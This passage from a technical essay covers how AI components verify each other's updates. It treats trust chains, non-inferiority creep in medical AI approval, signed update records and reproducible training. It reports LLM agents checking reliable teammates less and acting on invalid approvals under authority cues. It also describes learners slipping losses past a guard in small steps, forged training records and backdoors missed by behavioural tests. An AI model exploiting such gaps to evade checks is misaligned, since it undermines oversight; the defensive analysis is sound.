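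A result can also depend on assumptions that don't appear in it. The saving of €12 per request assumes that the shop can use the time for something else. If staff are on fixed hours with nothing else to do, the saving is zero and the update loses €3,600. The gate also counts only the refund as the loss from each fraud, but a bank may add a fee for a disputed payment. Christianson stresses that people often withhold such assumptions on purpose, for commercial reasons or to protect their privacy. In an agent with a single owner, the assumptions are more likely to be missing because nobody wrote them down. A component that adopts the gate's conclusion also adopts these assumptions, and it can't check them if it is told only that the update passed.

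Finally, uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose the gate is right about an update 95% of the time, and its result applies to the guard's payments 95% of the time. The chance that at least one of these fails can be as high as 5% + 5%, so the chain guarantees only 90%. In general, if link $i$ fails with probability $\epsilon_i$, then

$$\Pr[\text{every link holds}] \ge 1 - \sum_i \epsilon_i.$$

If each link holds 95% of the time, a chain of five is guaranteed to hold at least 75% of the time, and a chain of ten at least 50%. These are the worst cases, in which failures never coincide. If failures are independent, two links both hold 90.25% of the time and ten all hold about 60% of the time. If failures always coincide, the chain is as reliable as a single link, but a second component meant to catch the first one's mistakes would miss them.

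### When trust does carry over

Plenty of working systems do pass trust along, and they aren't all mistaken. One well-known example is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were handing out fake files. Each user, or peer, subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, sets negative results to zero, and scales the results to add up to 1. If $c_{ij}$ is the resulting score that peer $i$ gives peer $j$, then $i$ can rate a stranger $k$ by asking the peers it knows:

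$$t_{ik} = \sum_j c_{ij}\,c_{jk}.$$

Suppose $i$ gives one acquaintance a score of 0.6 and another 0.4, and they give the stranger 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The stranger's score is then $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. If the peers also ask friends of friends, and so on, they all end up with the same global score for each member of the network. In simulations, the method greatly reduced fake downloads even when 70% of the peers worked together to defeat it.

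The method assumes that peers who provide honest files will also give honest ratings. It also needs a few peers that everyone trusts from the start, such as the network's designers. At every step, the calculation gives these peers a fixed share of the weight, so that a group of attackers can't raise their scores just by rating each other highly. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and warn that they must not include any member of such a group. The scores are also relative, so two peers with equal scores may both be excellent or both mediocre. Nor do the scores distinguish a stranger from a peer with a bad record.

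Another assumption matters more for the refund agent. A single score is meaningful in a file-sharing network because everyone wants roughly the same thing, and a file that is authentic for one peer is authentic for all. The gate and the guard have different requirements, so a high score from one is much less informative for the other.

Subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain opinions, weakens second-hand advice according to how much the recipient trusts its source. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) describes an opinion by its belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1, and by a base rate $a$, the probability assumed without evidence. The opinion's probability is $P = b + au$. If A's trust in B has probability $P$, A multiplies the belief and disbelief in B's opinion by $P$ and assigns the rest to uncertainty.

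In the worked example, A's trust in B has a probability of 0.50. B's opinion on some question has a belief of 0.45, a disbelief of 0.35 and an uncertainty of 0.20. A's resulting opinion therefore has a belief of 0.225, a disbelief of 0.175 and an uncertainty of 0.60. With a base rate of 0.25, the probability is 0.50 for B's opinion and 0.375 for A's. If A completely distrusted B, A would learn nothing from B's opinion, which is sensible because an unreliable adviser's claim isn't evidence for the opposite.

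This handles growing uncertainty well. If the guard's trust in the gate is 0.95 and the gate's belief is 0.95, the guard's belief is about 0.90, and the difference becomes uncertainty. But Jøsang and colleagues acknowledge that such models have no benchmark to test them against, and that the value of long chains is debatable. The method also assumes that A's and B's beliefs concern the same statement. Discounting the claim "this update brings a net gain" doesn't turn it into a claim about fraud losses.

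Formal work on copies of a model gives the most precise conditions. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, compare an original that somebody already trusts with a copy that has either a different learning algorithm or different training data. Both systems assign probabilities to the possible answers for a given input. The paper defines four ways in which the copy can be as trustworthy as the original on that input:

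- Justifiably trustworthy: every answer has the same probability in both.
- Equally trustworthy: the answers that matter to the user have the same probability in both.
- Weakly trustworthy: the answers that matter are at least as probable in the copy, and both systems consider the same answers possible.
- Almost trustworthy: the answers that matter are at least as probable in the copy, but the answers that each system considers possible may differ.

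The looser definitions suit precautionary uses. A hospital may accept a copy that slightly overestimates severe hepatitis if the result only leads to more tests. All four relations are transitive when the input and the relevant answers stay the same. If the second step covers fewer relevant answers than the first, the relation carries over only for those answers. Ceragioli and Primiero describe their results on combining the relations as mostly negative. For example, two identical systems can each go through an endless series of almost trustworthy copies without the two lines ever agreeing exactly again. This is one reason a long series of acceptable steps needs its own check.

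We can treat the refund agent at 0.72 as a copy of the agent at 0.80. The two behave identically on requests that score outside the range from 0.72 to 0.80, so the old version's record carries over completely there, and the guard, like the gate, needs to check only the requests inside the range. For a request that scores 0.75, the probability of automatic payment goes from 0 to 1. Someone who cares about fast payment, and counts "pay" as the relevant answer, would call the new version almost trustworthy, while someone who cares about fraud, and counts "send to staff", wouldn't call it trustworthy in any of the four senses.

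Christianson also mentions a version of trust that is transitive because each party covers the losses that relying on its word may cause. If the returns department repaid the refund budget for every extra fraud, the €4,800 saving would cover the €3,600 in extra fraud, and the guard would not need to protect the budget from this update. This assumes that losses can be measured and repaid, which is plausible for refunds but much less so for an agent that can delete files or leak private data.

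Formal proof has a similar problem. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to approve a successor that works the same way. It has to conclude in advance that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If both use the same formal system $T$, then $T$ must prove statements of the form "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". By Löb's theorem, a system that includes basic arithmetic can prove such a statement only if it can already prove $\varphi$ itself. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are sound. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) shows that in the straightforward design an agent can approve only successors that use a weaker system than its own, so each generation can prove less than the last. The agent can still check a particular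 proof, because following its steps in $T$ establishes $\varphi$ directly. The refund components work with statistics instead of proofs, so this is only an analogy, but the guard can likewise check one threshold without a general guarantee that everything the gate releases is right.

### Separate records and bare scores

Some recent systems limit how far trust in an agent extends. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) presents software that decides what to keep when several agents write conflicting entries to a shared memory. The software keeps a separate reliability score for each agent in each domain, so an agent with an excellent score in coding still starts at a neutral 0.5 when it first writes about medicine. It updates a score only when an outside source confirms or refutes a claim. Between updates, the score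 drifts back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so an agent at 0.90 that writes nothing for a month drops to 0.70.

For high-stakes decisions, the design uses a cautious lower estimate that penalises short records. An agent that has been right 19 times out of 20 gets about 0.76 instead of 0.95. The refund guard could score the release gate the same way, without counting the gate's record on prompt changes as evidence about payment thresholds.

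When two entries conflict, the software scores each on how recent it is, how strong its evidence is and how reliable its author has been in that domain. It ignores the agents' self-reported confidence. If the scores are within 0.05 of each other, it keeps both entries. On a synthetic test, 69.2% of its decisions were correct, compared with 58.8% for a rule that always keeps the latest entry. But it decided only 57.7% of cases, while the simpler rule decided 96.6%. On two tests with real data, the improvement was small enough to be chance. Jlassi and colleagues didn't compare separate reliability records for each domain with a single score for all domains, so it remains a reasonable guess that separate records help.

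The drawback of keeping a separate record for each domain is that every new domain starts with almost no evidence. A system could use evidence from related domains, but then an agent could build a reputation on easy tasks and exploit it on harder ones.

Trust is even harder to pass on between companies. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) considers a personal assistant agent that is trying to rent a flat and hands part of the job to a letting agency's agent. The assistant may have a score for how well the planned action matches what its user wants. It can easily attach the score to its message, but the conversation behind the score stays with the assistant. The receiving agent can accept the score without checking it, recalculate it without the user's original words, or ask for the evidence, which would expose one company's private records to another.

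Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score can be worse than nothing, because it looks like data that somebody could check. Without a score, it would at least be clear that the receiver had to make its own judgement. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no method can transfer this kind of trust between companies without the underlying data. The paper includes no experiments.

The argument also applies to stored results within one company. An earlier check can be reused when the same party has the same question again, but not when a different party has it. The difficulty is milder for the refund agent because the guard and the gate belong to the same company. The gate can share its test cases and results along with the pass, as long as the guard doesn't treat that evidence as a conclusion about its own limit.

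A digital signature makes a message more reliable in only one respect. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on tasks such as paying an expense claim, where a message reports that somebody approved the claim but may not match the true record. The payment tool requires a proof made of signatures from the right people. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. The tool checks signatures by a fixed rule, so it necessarily blocked all these requests.

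That rule can't establish whether a signed statement is true. In a separate check on a single model, a false claim with a valid signature from a compromised signer could pass. Requiring two of three signatures forces an attacker to compromise two signers instead of one, but two honest signers relying on the same wrong record could still approve a false claim.

Signs of authority can also make models more compliant without making them more accurate. In an experiment with 24 tasks, authenticated delegation raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by about as much when it was true. Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues found no consistent increase from identity cues across three models, so the effect isn't universal. A guard should still treat the gate's signature as evidence that the gate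 approved this particular file, and get its evidence about fraud losses elsewhere.

### How much language-model agents check each other

If the guard is a language-model agent, its builder also needs to know whether it will keep checking. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this with a cooperative game in which four agents try to escape from a room. Each agent knows the answer to one of four puzzles. For the other three, it can see which teammates have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. It can pay one coin to look at a puzzle and solve it independently. The team escapes when an agent volunteers the correct password, which is made up of all four answers. A wrong password kills the agent that offers it, and if no agent volunteers, the game removes one at random.

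Three of the agents used the model under test, and the fourth followed a script so that Chen could control its reliability. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game on all teammates combined.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | With memory and a reliable teammate |
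|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60–85%. These are older models, and each had only five runs with the reliable teammate, but the reductions for those four are too large to be chance. Checking a reliable teammate less makes sense in this game, because an answer is right or wrong for everyone and past accuracy is a good guide. The same habit would be dangerous in the refund guard. Ten good releases would be evidence that the gate finds net gains, and the guard might then stop checking for fraud losses, even though the gate has never guaranteed that these stay within €2,000.

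Models also reacted differently to failures. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the unreliable teammate's puzzle, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, up from 3%. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, including teammates that had made no mistakes. Two failures close together caused much longer suspicion than two far apart. Claude Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate when the failures were close together and 24% when they were far apart, even though the second schedule included a more recent failure. A component that learned when to check updates this way might miss bad ones that keep arriving at long intervals.

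More checking didn't mean more safety. The model that never came to trust its teammates had the worst score in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. This result depends heavily on the game's rules, which punish a team for waiting. The refund guard loses little by waiting, because it can keep using 0.80 while it checks. Its builder can therefore require the second check for every release in the guard's code, instead of letting a model decide from experience when the gate is reliable enough to skip the check.

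## Stop small accepted losses from adding up

The spending guard refused 0.72 because it would add €3,600 in fraud per 10,000 requests, and the guard's limit is €2,000. Suppose the learner instead proposes 0.78, then 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72, and the twelve frauds are spread evenly over the range. Each step adds only €900, so a guard that compares each threshold with the previous one accepts all four steps, and the threshold still reaches 0.72. A learner that keeps trying can end up doing this without being designed to, because large steps fail and small ones pass. A guard that compares every proposal with the starting threshold of 0.80 accepts 0.78 (€900) and 0.76 (€1,800) but refuses 0.74 (€2,700).

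Like trust between components, "no worse than the last version, within a margin" doesn't carry along a chain. Let $q_k$ be an agent's accuracy after $k$ updates and $\epsilon$ the non-inferiority margin. If every update passes $q_{k+1} \ge q_k - \epsilon$, the only guarantee after $n$ updates is

$$q_n \ge q_0 - n\epsilon.$$

If accuracy starts at 0.90 and each update may lose up to 0.02 relative to the previous version, accuracy can fall to 0.88, then 0.86, and reach 0.70 after ten updates. Comparing each candidate with the original version instead keeps accuracy at or above 0.88, however many updates follow.

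Accuracy falls to 0.70 only in the worst case, where every update loses the full margin. If updates raised accuracy about as often as they lowered it, accuracy would mostly stay near 0.90. But a learner that is rewarded for speed will probably keep trading away a little accuracy, so its updates will tend to lower accuracy more often than they raise it. Larger tests don't prevent this, because none of the tests gave a wrong answer.

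### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial can accept a new drug that is slightly worse than an existing one. If each accepted drug becomes the comparison for the next trial, the accepted drugs can get steadily worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same effect in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They consider the risk higher there because software is much easier to change than a drug.

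Their starting point is an acceptability graph, in which each version of the software is a point and an arrow from $f$ to $f'$ means that $f'$ is an acceptable replacement for $f$. If $m_k$ is the score on measure $k$, the arrow exists when

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k.$$

Their simulations measure sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. Suppose version A scores 80% on both and the margin is 5 points. Version B has a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 81.25%, so it is an acceptable replacement for A because it gains on one measure and loses less than the margin on the other. Version C scores 78.75% on both, which makes it an acceptable replacement for B for the same reason. But C is worse than A on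 both measures, so it isn't an acceptable replacement for A. Requiring a gain at every step therefore doesn't prevent bio-creep. The margins must be zero to guarantee that the last version in a series of acceptable replacements is also an acceptable replacement for the first.

Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies. One approves every update and another approves none, both without testing. Two simple policies test each proposal at the usual 5% error level, one against the first approved version and the other against the latest. The last two limit errors over time and require each proposal to be an acceptable replacement for every version approved so far.

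The first of these, BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals. An approval is bad if the update is not an acceptable replacement for some earlier approved version. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. If BAC divided this allowance evenly, each proposal would get an error level of about 0.013 instead of 0.05. When a test leaves the window, the allowance it used becomes available again. With an infinitely long window, the policy would gradually use up its allowance and approve very little.

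The other policy, BABR, allows more errors when the software is clearly improving. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 × (1 + the expected number of new benchmarks). A benchmark is an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark. If three new benchmarks are expected in a window, the limit is 0.8. If the limit depended on the number of approvals instead, a manufacturer could easily raise it by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

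Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points on both measures. The four main designs were:

- Steady decline, 200 rounds. Each proposal loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures take turns.
- Rise and fall, 100 rounds. Proposals improve for 15 rounds, then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.
- Growing data, 40 rounds. The developer keeps retraining the same model on more patient records.
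- Large gains, 20 rounds. Each proposal aims to add 4 points on both measures to the version in use.

The table gives sensitivity in percent at the end of the run, followed by its average over the whole run.

| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall | Growing data | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 / 78.8 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 57.4 / 57.4 | 68.2 / 68.2 |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1 / 76.2 | 95.8 / 92.2 | 80.3 / 79.0 |
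| Compare with the latest | 71.5 / 76.1 | 80.1 / 79.1 | 95.6 / 84.0 | 80.2 / 77.1 |
| Compare with the first | 77.9 / 78.1 | 74.9 / 76.6 | 95.8 / 84.5 | 80.3 / 77.9 |
| BAC | 77.8 / 78.4 | 79.9 / 78.7 | 95.2 / 82.5 | 80.1 / 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 / 78.4 | 79.9 / 78.7 | 95.4 / 82.5 | 80.2 / 75.7 |

In the steady-decline case, the policy that compared each update with the latest version approved about nine updates. Sensitivity fell by 7.3 points and specificity by 6.8, so both ended outside the 5-point margin. The other policies that tested updates approved about one each and lost about a point.

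Comparing updates with the first version worked badly when the quality of proposals rose and fell. The first version was weak, so almost any update was an acceptable replacement, and the policy approved about 42, including many that undid earlier improvements. The policy that compared updates with the latest version approved fewer than three and ended 5.2 points higher. A fixed reference prevents the software from falling far below its starting point, but it doesn't protect later improvements.

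Error control mostly delayed updates. With growing data, BAC approved 2.2 updates on average and BABR 2.5, compared with 3.5 for the policy that compared each update with the latest version. This meant about one fewer useful approval per run and 1.5 points lower average sensitivity. Approving everything did 8.2 points better than the latest-version policy, so most of the delay came from testing at all rather than from the stricter error limits. With large gains, BAC and BABR approved about three updates each and the latest-version policy 3.4. The paper's text reports a 4-point difference between the final versions under BABR and the latest-version policy, but its table gives 80.2% for both.

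These results are somewhat favourable to strict policies because the learner kept making good proposals. A policy that missed a small improvement could approve a later version that included it. If a learner makes only one good proposal, failing to approve it does much more harm.

Error control also failed in another simulation, where the ranking of versions changed over time. All proposals were worse on average than the version in use, but some looked better for a while. BAC approved some of these and averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. The gap was 14 points at the end of the run, but that figure depends on when the run stopped. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking is fairly stable before using either policy. The refund shop would have to check this too, because a threshold that works well in spring may do badly during the Christmas returns.

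### When the reference must change

The shop may lose its fixed reference, because the company that supplies the refund agent's scoring model may withdraw that model, and then nobody can run the original agent on new requests. If the shop starts comparing each update with whatever version is in use that day, earlier losses are no longer counted in the total.

Lonkar therefore requires a bridge test before any change of reference. It compares the proposed reference with the old one on fresh cases, and the replacement goes ahead only if the lower confidence bound rules out a loss larger than a tolerance fixed in advance. Let $Q(A)$ be the true score of the version in use, $A^{(0)}$ the original reference, $K$ the number of replacements so far, $\rho_k$ the tolerance at each one, and $\epsilon_K$ the current margin. Then

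$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\left(\epsilon_K + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k\right).$$

The proof adds up the differences between successive references. With a margin of 0.02 and three replacements that each lose at most 0.01, the total loss is at most $0.02 + 3 \times 0.01 = 0.05$. If the original reference scored 0.90, the later ones score at least 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, and the version in use scores at least 0.85. The limit does not depend on the number of updates, because only replacements of the reference add to it. It holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ if bridge tests and ordinary tests share one error budget $\alpha$ and one sequence of attempt numbers.

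Without bridge tests, the shop would know only that each new reference had passed an ordinary test with a margin of 0.02. Three replacements would then allow a total loss of 0.08. If every adopted update became the new reference, the shop would again be comparing each version with the previous one.

Lonkar's formula doesn't count improvements, but the same proof allows them to be counted. If a bridge test shows that the new reference is at least 0.03 better, the shop can add 0.03 to the total instead of subtracting 0.01. The shop should therefore record the lower bound from each bridge test as well as the fact that it passed.

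A clearly better version also takes far fewer cases to confirm. With Lonkar's worst-case bound and staff investigating every case, about 3,900 cases were enough for an effect 0.10 above the pass mark. The number needed grows with the inverse square of that distance. A new reference as good as the old one is only 0.01 above a pass mark of −0.01, so it would need about 390,000 cases. One that is 0.04 better is 0.05 above the pass mark and would need about 15,600. Tests that count only the cases where the two versions differ can need far fewer, but they also need fewer as the distance grows.

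The bound holds only if every comparison uses the same measure and the same population of cases. Suppose a new reference is as accurate as the old one on lost parcels but 0.05 worse on broken goods. If broken goods make up 20% of requests, the loss is 0.01 and the reference passes. If their share later rises to 60%, the same replacement causes a loss of 0.03, and the shop can no longer rely on the total bound of 0.05. Lonkar says the terms then don't simply add up without a further argument connecting the populations. If the original still runs, the shop can avoid this problem by comparing it directly with the current version on today's requests.

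### How the FDA handles planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with an AI medical device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their impact.

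The previous version of the guidance, issued by the FDA in 2024, explains the tests in detail. It recommends comparing each modified device with both the original device and the last modified version. In one example, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, and the monitor's sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The manufacturer should also assess the cumulative effect of all planned changes. If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record any failure it can't resolve and leave the change out.

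These are recommendations, but US law fixes the reference in one situation. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an already authorised device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. This clearance resembles a bridge test but is looser, because the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether the changes under the plan were adequate.

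Comparing each update with both the original and the last version is better than using either alone, but small losses can still add up. Suppose a device starts at 0.80, improves to 0.95, and then loses 0.02 in each of eight updates. It ends at 0.79, yet every update passes both comparisons if the margin is 0.02. BAC would stop this decline because it compares each proposal with every approved version. The 2024 guidance also asks how a manufacturer will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version", which would stop the decline too if manufacturers include all of them.

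More rules may follow. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Rules for a guard that adopts updates for years

The spending guard should keep three versions in a form it can still run. For each one, it needs both the threshold and the model that produced the scores.

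| Version | What the comparison limits or shows | When the guard replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Total extra fraud losses | Rarely, and only after a bridge test |
| Best so far | How much of an earlier improvement an update may undo | When another version proves better on fresh cases |
| Incumbent | Whether the update brings a gain | At every adoption |

The limit against the best version can be looser than the limit against the original. Suppose a new fraud detector cuts losses by €5,000 per 10,000 requests. Later updates could use up that saving and another €2,000 before they reached the limit against the original. The owner may be happy to spend part of the saving on faster refunds, but should decide in advance how much. The guard should also rerun the best version on the new test cases, because its old score may have been partly luck.

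There are two good reasons to replace the original reference. The first is that it may soon stop working, for example because a supplier is withdrawing the scoring model. The guard then has to run the bridge test while both versions still work. The second is that the original may have become so weak that nearly every candidate passes against it. A candidate's failure against the original isn't a reason to replace it.

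The owner should set a limit on the total loss before the first replacement. If the limit is €4,000 per 10,000 requests, for instance, the guard could keep its €2,000 margin and allow four replacements with a loss of €500 each. After that, a new reference would have to show no loss, or the owner would have to explicitly accept a new starting point. Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approvals with a full review by human experts every couple of years, because their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance.

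For every attempt, including failures, the guard should record:

- the exact candidate, incumbent and reference versions
- the definition of the measure, and the source and dates of the cases
- the margin, the estimated difference from each reference and its lower confidence bound
- the attempt number.

For a change of reference, it should add the reason, the person who approved it and the running total of tolerated losses.

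As long as the original version still runs, the guard should also compare it directly with the current one about once a year, by running both on the same recent requests. If the loss is clearly larger than the recorded total allows, the requests have probably changed or one of the earlier tests was wrong. The guard should then stop adopting updates until someone finds out which.

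## Choose what the receiving component works out again

Once the spending guard has the versions to compare a new threshold with, its builder must decide how much of the earlier work it should repeat. The guard could add up the gate's test results again in a second, or wait weeks for staff to investigate its own requests. The choice depends on what the builder doubts. Repeating the sums shows whether the gate reported its test correctly, but not whether 0.72 suits the guard's payments.

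### What must come with the update

A guard that receives only "0.72, passed" can't repeat anything. Besides the learner's manifest, the gate should send what another component needs to run the test again:

| Item | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Exact version | The value 0.72, and digests of the scoring model and the agent's settings |
| Data references | The requests the learner used and the requests the gate used, with dates and digests |
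| Code | The scripts that chose 0.72 and scored the test, with their settings and random seeds |
| Claimed effect | A net gain of €1,200 per 10,000 requests, its confidence bound and the attempt number |
| Intended use | Automatic refunds in the home market |
| Expiry date | 31 March, or earlier if the scoring model changes |

The guard needs the digest of the scoring model to confirm that its own copy gives the same scores. The digest is easy to leave out because the model isn't part of the update. The expiry date matters because evidence gets old. Without one, a guard that was offline all winter could adopt a threshold in March because that threshold worked well on last summer's requests.

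Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose, but haven't tested, a similar record for actions that involve several companies. The manifest never changes, and later events such as a revocation or a dispute become separate signed entries. If the gate withdraws 0.72 in February, the guard can still read the information the gate had in January.

### What a signature proves

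The gate signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes 0.72 to 0.62 on the way, the check fails. A valid signature shows whose key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the update is right.

Li and Xia distinguish several problems that a valid signature does not rule out. The gate and the guard may interpret the fields differently, for example if the gate reports losses per 1,000 requests and the guard reads them as losses per 10,000. There may not be enough evidence for the decision. Or the update may break the guard's own rules, as 0.72 does by exceeding the limit on fraud losses.

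A signature also stays valid when the record is out of date, so somebody could resend an old release. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes signed records that include an expiry time and a nonce, a random number that lets the receiver recognise a record it has already seen. In the paper's test across three cloud data centres, issuing a record took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0, so the added time is hardly a reason to skip this.

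Updates that only make the receiver stricter need less checking than those that loosen it. In Quadri's *KYA* (2026), a system for governing agents, the receiver accepts a policy update only if the signature is valid, the update has not expired, it can only make the receiver's policy stricter, and, by default, a human operator approves it. Under such a rule, the refund guard could accept an increase from 0.80 to 0.85 without much further checking, because a higher threshold can't add fraud losses (although it does send more requests to staff). It would always refuse a decrease to 0.72. The guard could then only become stricter over time, so the shop also needs a way to check updates that loosen it.

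### Four ways to re-derive an update

| What the guard works out again | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported score | The update, the test cases and the scoring code | A wrong file, a slip in the sums, an invented result | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| The training | The learner's data, code, settings and starting version | Undeclared data, or an update that the stated method doesn't produce | Bad data or a bad method |
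| The fit, on the guard's own data | Enough of its own cases with known outcomes | An update that suits only the learner's cases | Errors in the method, or in both sets of data |
| The conclusion, by another method | A precise claim and a different kind of evidence | Mistakes in the learner's data, code or measure | Small effects, if the other method is less precise |

Recomputing the score checks whether the gate did what it reported, and rerunning the training checks whether the learner did. Both checks use the learner's or the gate's own evidence, so neither fully meets the definition of re-derivation. In the example with twelve frauds, both would confirm the earlier work, because neither applies the guard's limit on fraud losses.

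Recomputing the score is still worth doing because it takes little work. For the refund threshold, the guard recounts the gate's test results and should get exactly the same totals.

Re-verification is harder when the gate's evaluator is a language model that writes out a judgement on each request. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) suggests checking only parts of such a text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A checker can therefore give the same model the prompt and the first 700 tokens, let it write the next 50, and compare them with the original 50. The two sets should match exactly if the settings, software and hardware are the same. In the paper's test, Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds to write 792 tokens and 2.59 seconds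 to write the last 50 again.

Since a checker doesn't know where somebody may have altered the text, several checkers each pick segments at random. If $f$ of $k$ segments are false and each of $q$ checkers examines $r$ segments, the chance that at least one of them finds a false segment is

$$1 - \left[\binom{k-f}{r} \Big/ \binom{k}{r}\right]^q.$$

If two of 20 segments are false, ten checkers find at least one of them 65% of the time when each examines one segment, and 88% of the time when each examines two.

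The method saves work only by checking less of the text, since checking each token took slightly longer than generating it. Ten checkers who each check two segments do about as much work in total as one checker who regenerates the whole text, and the single checker would be certain to find the change. The method makes sense if many parties share the work, or if an occasional check is enough to discourage cheating.

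### Why the same training gives different weights

If the learner chose 0.72 with an ordinary script, the guard can run the script again and get 0.72. Neural network training is harder to repeat. It involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which a checker can reproduce by using the same random seed. But the results can still differ because computers round numbers as they calculate.

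Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into thousands of parts, and different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so tiny differences can grow.

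In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same networks on three types of GPU with the same software and seeds. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types didn't. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes determinism (getting the same result every time on one machine) from reproducibility (getting the same result on different machines). The "deterministic mode" in most training software provides only determinism.

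The same problem affects models after training. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of GPU and checked it on another, the check failed although nobody had changed anything. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that outputs can change with the number of GPUs and the number of requests processed together.

The simplest remedy is to keep everything the same, including the hardware. This works inside one company, but the guard then has to use the same type of machine as the learner. A more general remedy is to make all machines add numbers in the same order, which is slower because each machine can't use the order that suits it best. The slowdown is especially severe in large-scale reinforcement learning, where one program generates attempts and another trains on them. According to *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*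 (2026), making both programs use an agreed order can reduce training throughput by up to 91%.

Srivastava and colleagues instead let each machine add in its own order. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs and rounds after each layer, which removes most differences between machines. Occasionally two machines' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one machine may get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the other gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The trainer records which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, all pairs of GPU types produced identical weights.

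The auditor needed at most about 25 of these corrections per training step, but the trainer can't know in advance which ones, so it has to log an entry for every value. For GPT-2, a small language model, the log took about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 40 gigabytes for one pass through a text of 1.1 million tokens. A dishonest trainer could also choose some rounding directions to its advantage, but this would only let it choose among a small set of very similar models.

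A checker can also accept small differences between the two sets of weights, since honest training can vary between machines. But this tolerance also leaves room for dishonest changes, and Srivastava and colleagues point to attacks on earlier methods of this kind in which a trainer forges a training record that passes. Comparing behaviour would be more useful for the guard. It could repeat the training a few times, see how often the resulting models disagree about refunds, and require the released model to disagree with them no more often than that. This would show that the released model behaves normally on ordinary requests, but could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a rare input triggers.

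### What it costs to check a training run

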